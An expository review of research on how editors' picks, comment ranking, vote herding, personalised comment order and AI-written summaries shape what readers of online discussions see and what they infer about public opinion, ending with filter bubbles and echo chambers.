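Most of these studies cannot show whether editors slant the opinions readers see, because they measure length, vocabulary, tone and relevance, none of which reveals which side a comment takes. A long, polite comment with a varied vocabulary can argue for or against a policy. Software that scores a comment as positive may be responding to praise for the article, affection for a politician or delight at an opponent's defeat.

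An editor who picks comments for their style can unintentionally favor one side. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments support street cameras and 40 oppose them. Half of the opponents write more than 50 words, but only a quarter of the supporters do. An editor who picks at random from the longer comments chooses among 20 opponents and 15 supporters. Opponents then make up 40% of the discussion but, on average, 57% of the picks, even though the editor never considered anyone's opinion. In practice, this effect depends on whether the two sides write differently, which probably varies by issue.

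The little direct evidence on political stance comes from The New York Times, where moderators seem to favour minority views deliberately. Juarez Miro found that the readers' favourites mostly shared liberal values, while the NYT Picks included praise for Donald Trump and Kavanaugh and criticism of feminism. One moderator told McInnis and colleagues about five or six "really hardcore conservative people" who wrote good comments that readers never voted up. The moderator would look for their comments first. Another said that a lopsided discussion would not get equal numbers of picks from each side. The moderators seem to want to show a range of views without suggesting that they are equally common.

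Juarez Miro goes further and calls the resulting debate artificial, created by the newspaper rather than its readers. That is fair if the picks are supposed to reflect how many commenters hold each view. But commenters don't represent all readers. At *Der Standard*, women make up 45% of online readers and only 20% of active commenters, so picks that matched the comments would still misrepresent the readership. An editor who wants to show the best arguments on each side needs a third kind of selection. People who accuse editors of slanting a discussion should say which standard they are using.

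Juarez Miro's analysis is also one researcher's reading of comments on one controversy, and it does not count how many picks took each side. A better test, which none of these studies runs, would classify the stance of every comment in many discussions, then check whether editors were more likely to pick one side's comments over the other's when length and quality were similar. The test would be especially useful at *Der Standard*, where journalists can pin comments under their own articles and might be tempted to choose favorable ones.

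### When readers see only approved comments

The New York Times screens comments before publication, so researchers normally never see the rejected ones. Muddiman and Stroud could study them only because the newspaper gave them the full archive. Moderators had rejected 1.4 million comments, 14.5% of the total. Profanity was by far the strongest predictor of rejection in the study, and moderators rejected 54% of the comments that contained it. Muddiman and Stroud tested for political words but not for the position a comment took, so they can't rule out a political bias in rejections.

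The rejection rate limits how large such a bias could be. If 1,000 comments were evenly divided between two sides and moderators rejected 145, all from one side, the published discussion would divide 58.5% to 41.5%. That would be a serious distortion, but it requires an extreme assumption. Picks have no such limit, because if moderators highlight 20 comments out of 500, all 20 could come from the same side, even if that side wrote only a tenth of the discussion.

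A publisher that approves only a handful of comments combines the two powers, since its picks are the whole discussion. A suspicious reader of *Der Standard* can scroll past the pinned comments and see what other people wrote, but under strict advance approval, neither readers nor outside researchers have anything to compare the published comments with. Rajadesingan had this problem even with The New York Times, which publishes most submissions. The quality of published comments barely changed after the software arrived, but Rajadesingan could not see the rejected ones, and so could not tell whether readers were submitting much the same comments as before or moderators had changed what they let through.

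## How the order of comments changes the discussion a reader sees

Suppose 500 readers comment on a plan to install street cameras, 250 in favour and 250 against. If the comments appear in random order, a visitor who reads ten of them will see five in favour on average. Now an editor pins four comments, all in favour. The visitor reads those four, then six of the remaining 496, of which 246 are in favour:

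4 + 6 × 246/496 ≈ 7

By moving 0.8% of the comments and deleting none, the editor raises the expected number in favour from five in ten to about seven in ten. To get the same result by deletion, with the rest in random order, the editor would have to remove about 143 of the 250 opposing comments.

The change is larger if the visitor only notices which side seems to be winning. About 38% of visitors would see a majority in favour among their ten comments in random order, compared with about 89% when the four comments are pinned.

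All of this depends on how far people read.

| Comments read | Expected share in favour, random order | Expected share in favour, four pins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 54% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |

Böwing and Gildersleve cite research in which users of some platforms viewed only 3% of comments. That would be 15 of these 500 comments, and with the pinned comments in place, about 63% of those 15 would be in favour.

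The example assumes an editor who pins comments from only one side. Pinning two from each side would leave the average at five in ten, and the New York Times moderators who have described their work say they try to show a range of views. The example therefore shows how much four pins can shift the mix of comments a reader sees, but it doesn't measure how often editors pin only one side.

### Comparing 66 ways to order a discussion

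A newspaper has other ways to change the top of a discussion. Böwing and Gildersleve took the *Der Standard* discussions and rearranged each of them on a computer in 66 ways, by combining three choices:

- 11 basic orders. Seven are simple: newest, oldest, random, most upvotes, most downvotes, fewest downvotes, and upvotes minus downvotes. The other four use statistical models to predict which comments will get upvotes or become editors' picks.
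- Pinning the editors' picks at the top, or leaving them where the basic order puts them.
- Hiding replies, keeping them under the comments they answer, or ranking them as separate comments.

They compared the results on four features that software can score: variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, emotional tone and similarity to the article. They devised the Feature-Oriented Ranking Utility Metric (FORUM) to measure how early an order shows the comments that score high on a feature.

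1. Add up the scores of the comments as a reader moves down the list.
2. At each position, subtract the total that a random order would be expected to reach by then.
3. Divide the difference by the largest one possible. If the total is above the random one, that is the gap between the best possible order and random. If it is below, it is the gap between random and the worst possible order.
4. Average the ratios over all positions.

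The best possible order gets 1, the worst gets −1 and a random one gets about 0.

Suppose a site shows five comments that score 4, 5, 1, 3 and 2 for variety of vocabulary, in that order. The average score is 3, so in a random order each comment would add an average of 3 to the total.

| Comments read | Total so far | Random order | Best order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
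| 2 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The four ratios average 0.58. There is no fifth row because every order reaches the same total of 15 once the reader has seen everything.

The metric also works for opinions that someone has classified. If each comment in favour of the street cameras scores 1 and each comment against scores 0, the four pins produce an expected FORUM score of 0.74 over the first ten comments but only 0.04 over the whole discussion. Measuring the whole discussion will therefore miss most of the effect of pinning.

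Böwing and Gildersleve also found that pinning had little or no effect across whole discussions but a clearer effect across the first ten comments. The table shows how much two of the changes raised the score for the first ten comments, compared with a baseline of random order, no pins and separately ranked replies.

| Change | Variety of vocabulary | Reading difficulty | Similarity to the article |
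|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning editors' picks | +0.096 | +0.052 | +0.046 |
| Ordering by predicted upvotes | +0.418 | +0.271 | +0.299 |

Ordering by predicted upvotes also made the first ten comments somewhat more negative in tone (−0.124). Hiding replies raised the comments' similarity to the article by 0.178. When a site makes several of these changes at once, the effects don't simply add up, and some combinations cancel or reverse an effect.

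Böwing and Gildersleve conclude that algorithms often change the display more than pins do. Their figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they applied every order to every discussion, though only about a quarter of the discussions had any picks to pin. If the whole effect on vocabulary came from that quarter, pinning raised the score in those discussions by roughly 0.37, not far below the 0.418 for predicted upvotes. The prediction model also uses vocabulary, reading difficulty and similarity to the article as inputs, so it partly sorts comments by the same features the metric measures.

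*Der Standard* shows the newest comments first by default, with replies in their threads and picks pinned, rather than ordering comments by predicted upvotes. This default order was close to random on all four features. That is somewhat reassuring, but the default could still favour one side of a dispute if that side's supporters tend to comment later.

Readers who switch tabs to see both the ten oldest and the ten newest comments still get a skewed sample. The hardest comments to read tend to arrive in the middle of a discussion, so both sets will be simpler than average.

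The comparison shows that reordering the same comments can greatly change what a site displays at the top of a discussion. No reader saw these rearranged discussions, however, and Böwing and Gildersleve describe the effects of ranking on users' behaviour as still unstudied. Order can decide what people read only if they concentrate on the top.

### Whether people concentrate on the top

Some of the best evidence that order affects what people read comes from search engines. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, describe a study by Joachims and colleagues, who found that people clicked on highly ranked Google results regardless of their quality or relevance, because they trusted Google's ranking. Readers of a comment section sorted by time have no such reason to trust the order, though they still have to pick a comment to read first.

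Chan and colleagues studied Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate communities. Its r/popular feed gathers the most active posts from most of these communities and shows them to everyone in the same order. The researchers recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. They then estimated how many comments a post at each rank gained by the next recording, adjusting for its age, its earlier comments and votes, and the size of its community.

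A typical post in first place gained about one ordinary comment a minute. The rate fell fairly steadily from second place to 80th, then dropped sharply. A post in 85th place is unlikely to be much worse than one in 75th, so the sharp drop looks more like a limit on how far people scroll than a difference in quality.

Posts near the top also attracted a larger proportion of undesired comments, meaning those that software classed as toxic or that had disappeared, presumably because a moderator removed them. But the ratio of undesired to other comments fell by only 0.064% with each step down the feed.

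The audit can't show how much of the commenting a post's rank caused, because comments and votes also raise that rank. A post with twice as many recent votes as another had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many total comments had 92% higher odds. But a post with twice the score (upvotes minus downvotes) had 48% lower odds, which is surprising for a feed of popular posts. Chan and colleagues suspect that their statistical model is missing an important influence they did not observe.

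The audit also covers whole posts, not the comments beneath them, and it counts what people wrote, though most readers of a post probably never comment. Its finding still agrees with experimental evidence, including a test in which a lower rank cut engagement by about 40%. The premise seems safe for long feeds. It is also very plausible for comment sections, but none of these studies tests it there directly.

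### How early votes influence later ones

When comments are sorted by upvotes, readers can see one another's votes, and early voters influence later ones. This gives early voters extra sway over a decision that sorting by upvotes appears to transfer from editors to readers in general.

MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes an experiment, published in 2013, in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor spent five months randomly altering the ratings of comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. When a comment had received a false upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to give it a real one. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 66 would do so after a false upvote. The effect lasted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

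On this site, at least, it was easier to promote a comment with a false vote than to bury one. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes, which more than offset the downvotes.

The effect also varied by subject. False upvotes attracted more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or fun. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Matthew Jackson, an economist who was not involved, wondered whether how subjective or emotional an issue is might explain it.

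Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that where a rating ends up depends on where it happened to start. The 32% increase concerns the next viewer, so it probably comes from the visible score and not from a better place on the page. On a site that sorts comments by votes, the same upvote also moves the comment up, so more people see it. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment with online music markets that supports this. When the researchers ranked songs by total downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict than when they ranked them at random.

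Pinned comments can enter the same loop. At *Der Standard*, they have many more upvotes than other comments, and if the pins cause even part of that difference, the moderators' choices also influence the "most upvotes" tab. A reader who distrusts the four pinned comments supporting street cameras, and switches to that tab to see what other readers think, may find the same four comments.

### The same comments in a different order

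Some platforms now personalise the order of comments as well as posts, so readers of the same discussion may see different comments first. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, personalises its comment rankings and tries to increase the time users spend reading comments, according to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026). TikTok's software also chooses the order of comments, and users can't switch to another order, such as newest first.

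To find out whether TikTok orders comments differently depending on a person's politics, Yan and Wu created 25 automated accounts in April 2025. Ten searched for left-leaning channels such as MSNBC and watched their videos, and ten did the same with right-leaning channels such as Fox News. Each of these 20 accounts watched 50 videos a day for at least three days. The other five watched nothing and served as a control group. In an earlier trial, watching partisan videos alone had not changed TikTok's recommendations much, but searching for the channels by name had.

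Yan and Wu then checked that TikTok had detected each account's leaning. They kept 17 of the 20 trained accounts, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning. On average, 45% of the videos TikTok recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right, while 41% of those it recommended to the right-leaning accounts leaned right and 6% leaned left.

All 22 accounts then opened the comments on the same 65 videos about the 2024 American presidential election. The videos came from politically neutral channels and had a reasonable number of comments from both sides. Yan and Wu focused on the top ten comments and compared them in two ways.

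The first comparison measured how much two accounts' sets of comments differed, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average was below 0.08 for every video. Two sets of ten that differ by one comment would score 0.18, so most pairs of accounts probably had exactly the same ten comments.

Yan and Wu also compared the order of those comments. Any two accounts may see slightly different orders for reasons unrelated to politics, so they checked whether the order differed more between accounts on opposite political sides than between accounts on the same side. On most videos it didn't, but on about a quarter it clearly did.

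TikTok's website shows only five or six comments at a time, so the order of the top ten determines which ones a user sees first. If five of the ten come from each side, one order could fill the first screen with a single side's comments and another could divide it evenly. Users shown either order would have the same ten comments and could scroll down to see the rest.

Whether TikTok reorders comments to suit people's politics is much less certain. Yan and Wu examined the 14 videos with the strongest differences, but most had one-sided comments, which left little to rearrange. Only five had comments mixed enough to be useful, all from C-SPAN, an American public affairs channel. On one, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments in second, third and fourth place. The pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent, and on one video right-leaning accounts saw more of them in fourth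 place than left-leaning accounts did.

Testing ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment takes 100 comparisons. About five of these would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, so a few significant differences are weak evidence of a political pattern. Yan and Wu present this part as an exploratory case study, which seems right.

The accounts were also much less active than real users. They never liked a post or followed anyone, and other researchers have found that these actions affect personalisation on TikTok the most. A person with years of likes might see comments in a more personalised order than these accounts did after a few days.

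### AI summaries of discussions

Readers without time for 500 comments can now often read a one-paragraph summary instead. Amazon began testing AI summaries of customer reviews in 2023, and the Chinese social network Weibo added summaries of posts on trending topics in 2024. Meta has tested summaries of Facebook comments, according to Social Media Today. MediaPost's *'The Washington Post' Offers A New Commentary Experience* describes Conversations, the newspaper's comment system for subscribers, which also includes summaries. In its announcement, quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post is launching an AI-heavy, subscriber-only comments system*, the newspaper promised subscribers "their peers' dominant takeaways and reactions".

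When comments are ranked, each one stays in its author's words, and readers can stop anywhere. A summary gives every reader the same account in words that no commenter wrote, and someone has to decide how to describe a disagreement. For example, "Many readers support the cameras, while others worry about privacy" would fit a 400 to 100 split as well as the 250 to 250 split in the opening example.

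AI summaries of comments can include criticism of the site that publishes them. Press Watch's *Washington Post readers revolt against Bezos's editorial board* (2025) collected AI summaries of comments on the Post's editorials and opinion columns, and many of them report that readers disagreed with the newspaper. In one, the comments "reflect a strong sentiment in favor of taxing the wealthy more heavily". An editor choosing which comments to pin might have shown less of this disagreement. But the phrase "strong sentiment" gives no number, so a reader would have to go through the comments to find out how strong it was.

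#### How Weibo's summaries differ from the posts

The most detailed check of such summaries against their sources concerns Weibo. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, collected the summaries for 2,421 trending hashtags from November 2024, along with 644,485 posts by users on the same topics. Weibo's software selects about nine posts per topic, out of an average of 266, and summarises only those.

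Liu and Zhang could therefore examine the selection and the writing separately. They used a language model to score emotional tone on a scale that typically runs from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

| Text | Average tone |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts that the software selected | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

Selecting the posts and writing the summary both made the discussion look more cheerful, but the writing accounts for about nine tenths of the change. Some of that may come from the measurement, since a model may score a tidy paragraph as more positive than an angry post just because of its style. Liu and Zhang noticed that the software tended to select posts by verified institutions and by people with many followers. They also point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online. A summary tool built elsewhere might have a different or smaller bias.

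At the time, Weibo had summaries for only some trending topics, so Liu and Zhang could compare how the tone of posts changed on topics with and without them. They found no detectable effect on the tone of later posts, whether the summary was positive or negative. This may be because few people saw the summaries, which users could read only by scrolling down to a folded box and clicking on it.

#### What summaries do to readers

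Experiments can make sure that people see a summary of the discussion. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated discussions of political topics and tested two kinds of summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The other described the main arguments in prose, and it led people to see polarised discussions as balanced and to change their opinions less.

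A neutral summary is hard to write, because leaving out the numbers gives readers a false impression of the discussion, while including them adds to the pressure to agree with whoever chose to comment. The prose summaries also seem to have weakened the discussion's influence on its readers, which complicates the worry about persuasion.

Summaries can also affect the discussion that follows. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated platforms. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but engaged less, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. If that happens on a real site, each new summary will partly describe responses to the last one.

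The Washington Post's experience looks similar. In a 2025 presentation to the news media association INMA, the Post's head of product reported that quality had gone up and engagement among the existing audience had gone down. The Post had also made several other changes to its comments, including adding AI-written questions to start conversations, so the summaries may explain only part of these results.

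Order still matters when a site offers a summary, because the site has to decide where to put it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, including a camera and a box of bin bags. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of the reviews or four of the reviews, then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had prepared a positive and a negative version of every summary, which covered the same features in nearly the same words.

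The summary moved participants' attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points on average when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position, and participants tended to side with them when they conflicted with the summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

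Few people have strong opinions about bin bags, and a summary would probably have less influence on someone who had already made up their mind about abortion or immigration. But if the result applies even partly to comment sections, a summary has the most influence when a site puts it above the comments.

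## What readers infer about public opinion from the comments they see

A visitor who reads ten comments and finds seven in favour of street cameras may conclude that most people in the city want them. The perceived opinion climate is what a person believes most other people think about an issue. It can differ from both actual public opinion and the person's own view. Comments may therefore influence what readers believe others think about the cameras, even if no reader changes sides.

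In the Engaging News Project's *Survey of Commenters and Comment Readers* (2016), Americans who read news comments without writing any said they did so mostly to learn what others thought or to be entertained. But the commenters whose views they see are a small and unusual group. About 35% of Americans only read news comments, and 14% had ever written one. Commenters were more often male than those who only read, and had less education and lower incomes.

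Women are underrepresented among commenters at *Der Standard*, where some 73,000 active users write more than 20 million comments a year, according to Böwing and Gildersleve. That is an average of about 270 each, so unlike responses to a poll, the comments can include many from the same person.

### Judging the public from a few cases

People often judge a large group by the individual members they have met or read about. Communication researchers call this exemplification, and the individual cases exemplars. Journalists rely on it when they interview passers-by about a new tax. According to research reviewed in *Perceptions of Opinion Climate in Online Comments and Among the General Public* (Hyun, Jung and Seo, 2024), such interviews influence audiences' estimates of public opinion more than poll results do, probably because a person's story is easier to remember than a percentage.

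Seeing more exemplars of an opinion should influence readers more. *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence* (Zerback and Fawzi, 2017) gives two possible reasons. Readers who have seen an opinion often may recall more instances of it, or the opinion may come to mind more easily and they mistake that ease for frequency. Comments should also affect readers' guesses about what internet users think more than their guesses about what the whole population thinks, because commenters are more similar to other internet users.

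### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that beliefs about public opinion can change which opinions people express. The theory, known as the spiral of silence, runs as follows:

1. People watch the news media and those around them to judge which opinions have support.
2. They compare their own opinion with what they think the majority believes.
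3. Those who feel outnumbered fear isolation and say less, while those who feel they are in the majority speak more freely.
4. The outnumbered opinion becomes harder to find and looks rarer than it is.
5. Other people take its absence as evidence, and more of its supporters fall silent.

The theory applies only to controversial issues with a moral charge, where someone could lose friends for holding the wrong opinion. The process starts with people judging what others think, and comments give them a new way to do that. An editor who pins four comments in favour of the cameras could make opponents feel outnumbered before any of them has fallen silent. But someone who comments under a pseudonym, among strangers, has less reason to fear isolation.

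### What comments do to perceived public opinion

Researchers can test the early steps by showing everyone the same article or video and varying the comments beneath it. Zerback and Fawzi did this with 364 members of a German online panel. Participants watched a 35-second video of a young immigrant bullying a German child. Most then saw a Facebook discussion about whether to expel violent immigrants. It had either two or ten comments, which were all for expulsion, all against it or evenly divided. A control group of 58 saw only the video. Everyone then estimated what percentage of Germans, and of German internet users, supported expulsion.

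| What participants saw | Estimated support among all Germans | Estimated support among internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| Ten comments for expulsion | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Ten comments against expulsion | 44.3% | 39.3% |

Reading ten comments produced a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in estimates of opinion among internet users and 13.5 points in estimates of opinion among Germans in general. The second result is less certain because it reached statistical significance only when Zerback and Fawzi left out the groups that saw divided comments. Reading two comments made no detectable difference to the estimates.

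Nearly all of the effect came from comments against expulsion. The video had perhaps already convinced participants that most people would want violent immigrants expelled, so comments that agreed did little to change that impression. An editor may likewise change readers' impressions more by pinning comments that contradict the article than by pinning ones that echo it.

The estimates of public opinion differed even after Zerback and Fawzi allowed for participants' own opinions. In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Do Others' Reactions to News on Internet Portal Sites Tell Us*, Lee and Jang (2010) also found that comments can affect readers' estimates of public opinion without changing their own opinions. They showed people an article with other readers' reactions, either as written comments or as an overall approval rating. Critical comments made participants think the public disagreed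 more with the article, whereas poor ratings did not. The comments changed participants' own opinions only among those less inclined to analytical thinking.

### Effects on the article and on readers' own opinions

Comments can also change how people read the article above them. *That's Not the Way It Is* (Lee, 2012) describes an experiment in which people who read comments opposed to their own view believed that the public was against them. They also thought the news report was more biased against their side, although its text was the same for everyone. Both effects appeared only among people who felt personally involved in the issue. On social media, users often see comments before they open the article. *Social media users (under)appreciate the news* (2021) reports an experiment with 690 people in which comments read before the article also made the news seem biased.

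The largest collection of evidence on readers' own opinions is Chen and Xia's (2024) meta-analysis, *Are online users influenced by what other users say*, which pooled 44 studies comparing the effects of favourable and unfavourable comments. The last column of the table converts the paper's correlations into the chance that a random reader of favourable comments would give a more favourable answer than a random reader of unfavourable ones. The conversion assumes equal groups and bell-shaped distributions. If comments had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

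| Outcome | Studies | Pooled correlation | Chance of a more favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes about the issue | 31 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Expressing an opinion that matches the comments | 5 | 0.26 | 65% |
| Rating of the original article or post | 10 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Emotions | 4 | 0.16 | 59% |
| Behaviour, or intended behaviour | 13 | 0.09 | 55% |

The effects on attitudes are sizeable and those on behaviour are small. However, they come from comparisons of opposite extremes, so the effect of favourable comments compared with none is probably smaller. The average for attitudes also covers very different subjects. Three of the five largest correlations, between 0.56 and 0.72, come from studies of brands or companies. Comments had much less effect on attitudes to flu vaccination (0.07), COVID-19 vaccination (0.03) and marijuana (0.08), on which many participants presumably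 already had a view. The meta-analysis does not cover perceived public opinion, so it cannot confirm the German result.

Strength of opinion also mattered in a 2025 preprint, *Influence of social media comments on opinions about news*, in which 220 Americans and 220 Germans saw real Facebook headlines with real comments. Participants in both countries shifted their opinions towards those in the comments, and those with weak attitudes or little confidence in their first answer shifted most.

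Comments may change minds partly by changing what readers think the public believes. *When and How User Comments Affect News Readers' Personal Opinion* (Chung, Jang and Lee, 2020) reports an experiment with 596 people in which comments agreeing with participants made them think both the public and the article were more on their side, which in turn hardened their opinions. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) found that comments on a blog post changed participants' perceptions of how many other readers agreed with the post, and that this perceived consensus influenced their own beliefs. In both experiments, the researchers assigned the comments but not the perceptions, so the evidence that perceptions influenced participants' own views is correlational.

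Tone can matter even when the comments take the same positions. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) tested polite and rude versions of comments under a blog post about a nanotechnology product. The study had 1,183 participants, according to *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* (2013), an article by two of the researchers. Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* reports that among participants already wary of the technology, 46% of those who read polite comments considered the risks high and 43% low. Of those who read rude comments, 52% considered the risks high and 32% low.

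Across the whole sample, rude comments polarised readers by how religious they were and how much they supported the technology. The effect was on their own judgements of risk, not on their perception of public opinion, but it suggests that an editor who picks only polite comments can influence readers' opinions without favouring either side.

### Who falls silent

The evidence for the later steps of the spiral is weaker. Zerback and Fawzi asked participants whether they wanted to add a comment. Among supporters of expulsion, 44.7% of those who had read agreeing comments did (about 21 of 47), compared with 21.2% of those who had read opposing ones (about 7 of 33). The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Opponents of expulsion were, if anything, slightly more likely to want to comment after reading opposing comments (46.2%) than after reading agreeing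 ones (39.5%).

The comments that participants wrote would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge the group's opinion. Supporters of expulsion made up 44% of the sample and opponents 41%, but only 7% of the comments argued for expulsion and 65% argued against it.

Other experiments suggest that some people are more likely to comment when they are outnumbered. In *Staying Silent and Speaking Out in Online Comment Sections*, Duncan, Pelled and colleagues (2020) put comments representing five opinion climates under the same story and found that people with strong opinions were more likely to comment when the climate was against them. In *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, Buder and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 320 German students and found that the more participants disagreed with a comment, the more likely they were to reply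 to it. In *Spirals of speaking out*, Kunst, Toepfl and Dogruel (2020) showed people anti-refugee comments, some of which also claimed that such views were being suppressed. That claim made people who distrusted mainstream coverage of refugees more eager to speak.

It is also unclear whose disapproval people fear. In an online experiment by Nekmat, agreement with the other commenters in a forum made people more likely to give an opinion, but agreement with public opinion polls did not. If people respond mainly to other commenters, a curator could affect who speaks in a discussion without changing anyone's beliefs about national opinion. Mildly interested people may drop out when outnumbered while committed ones argue back, which would make the comments even less representative. The combined results fit this pattern, though none of these experiments tests it directly.

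### From one reading to a lasting belief

In experiments of this kind, researchers usually show people one set of comments and question them immediately, while the comments are fresh and other sources of information are absent. The participants are also often unrepresentative. *Understanding News-Related User Comments and their Effects* (Wahba, Kubin and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, found that 37% of studies used student samples and fewer than 3% used representative ones.

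Hyun and colleagues looked for the same effects in ordinary life by surveying 1,315 users of Naver and Daum, the two portals that dominated online news in South Korea. The portals' comment sections leaned in opposite directions. Just before the survey, in February 2019, 89.5% of the most-liked comments on Naver about President Moon Jae-in and the administration were critical, compared with 40.4% on Daum. The researchers asked users how often they read the comments on each portal and what percentage of the public they thought approved of the president.

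Those who read Naver's comments more gave lower estimates and those who read Daum's more gave higher ones, by about two percentage points per standard deviation of reading in each case. Both differences almost disappeared once Hyun and colleagues accounted for people's own opinions of the president. Those opinions predicted the estimates far better, at about nine points per standard deviation, because people tend to assume that others agree with them.

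Hyun and colleagues find this reassuring, but two different explanations fit the survey results. The president's supporters may have preferred Daum and assumed that most Koreans agreed with them, in which case the comments had no effect. Or Daum's comments may have made readers more favourable to the president, and those readers then assumed that others felt the same. In that case, adjusting for personal opinion removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

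The average estimate, 46.9%, was close to the 47.5% approval in Gallup Korea's polls. Individual estimates were off by an average of 11.8 points, but the errors cancelled out. The survey therefore makes it unlikely that reading comments has a large effect on perceived public opinion separate from its effect on personal opinion, at least for a president whose approval ratings are constantly in the news. Comments might matter more on a local question that nobody polls, such as street cameras.

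To settle the matter, researchers would have to show different comments to different groups of regular readers for several months, then ask them some weeks later what they think other people believe. Field experiments on feeds come closer to this than the studies of comments described here.

### Whether readers discount selected comments

A reader can learn more about what commenters think from random comments than from pinned ones. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 50% or 80% of commenters support a plan to install cameras, then reads four supportive comments. If the comments were chosen at random, all four would be supportive 6% of the time at 50% support and 41% of the time at 80% support, so the reader should now be about 87% sure that support is 80%. But if an editor would have pinned four supportive comments in either case, they are no evidence of how common support is,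 and the reader should still consider the two levels equally likely.

Chung and colleagues ran the closest test of whether people reason this way. Some participants saw readers' comments under the article, while others saw them quoted within it, where a journalist had evidently selected them. The quoted comments had less influence on perceived public opinion, partly because participants remembered them less well. Participants' suspicions that someone could manipulate the comments did not explain the difference. A pinned comment is likely to be easier to remember than an ordinary one, so this result gives little reason to expect readers to discount pinned comments.

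Koreans have particular reason to distrust online comments, because a court convicted a group of bloggers of using software to generate comments and millions of recommendations during the 2017 presidential campaign. Hyun and colleagues suggest that this distrust may limit how much comments influence readers' perceptions of public opinion. But they did not measure distrust, and readers who know that comments are unrepresentative still have to guess in which direction and by how much.

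Readers could still be persuaded by pinned comments even if they didn't treat them as representative of public opinion. *User-Generated Opinion* (Winter, Krämer and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 252 people, in which comments critical of an article influenced readers when they were well argued, but not when they only stated an opinion. New York Times moderators use argument quality as one of their criteria for choosing picks.

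## Filter bubbles, echo chambers and what feeds show people

If comments can mislead readers about what the public thinks, a personalised feed could mislead different readers in different directions. A supporter of street cameras might see mostly posts in favour of them and an opponent mostly posts against, and each could conclude that most of the city agreed with them. People describe this worry with two metaphors, the filter bubble and the echo chamber, and often use them interchangeably.

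### Two different ideas

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of views produced by personalisation. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term and used it as the title of his 2011 book. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser recalled reading that Google personalised searches for everyone. He tested this with a friend, and they got almost entirely different results. He objected that this filtering was mostly invisible.

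An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly meet and reinforce views they already share, whatever the cause. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked in his book *Republic.com* (2001) whether it was good for democracy that people could read only what they wanted to. He worried mainly about people's own choices. *Democracy and the Internet*, an essay from the same year, describes websites such as Zatso.com, where users picked the subjects of a "personal newscast".

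Sunstein argued that a diverse democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen and to have some experiences in common. Like-minded groups expose their members to little of that material, and they tend to become more extreme as they talk. This happens because members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour and adjust their positions so that the others will think well of them.

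Filter bubbles and echo chambers can each exist without the other. Someone who watches videos opposing street cameras, never comments and knows no other viewers may end up with a feed full of such videos. This person is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, because there is no group. Opponents of the cameras might also start a mailing list that sends every message to every member in the order it arrives. The list is an echo chamber because members hear only from each other, but it is not a filter bubble because nothing is personalised.

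Some philosophers use a stricter definition. C. Thi Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders, so showing them opposing views would not free them. Hartmann and colleagues found that hardly any empirical research measures echo chambers in this sense.

### The argument and an early example

The filter-bubble argument has four steps:

1. Software learns each person's preferences from their clicks, likes and viewing time.
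2. It shows them more of what they agree with.
3. They encounter a narrower range of views.
4. People with different views see different things, and public debate splits.

Engagement-based ranking learns from users' behaviour, but people do not always agree with what they respond to. Pariser's definition of the filter bubble allowed for this, since it included "the things that most compel you to click", such as sex and gossip. Hartmann and colleagues describe the filter bubble more narrowly, as exposure to content similar to the user's beliefs, so a feed full of infuriating posts fits Pariser's definition but not theirs.

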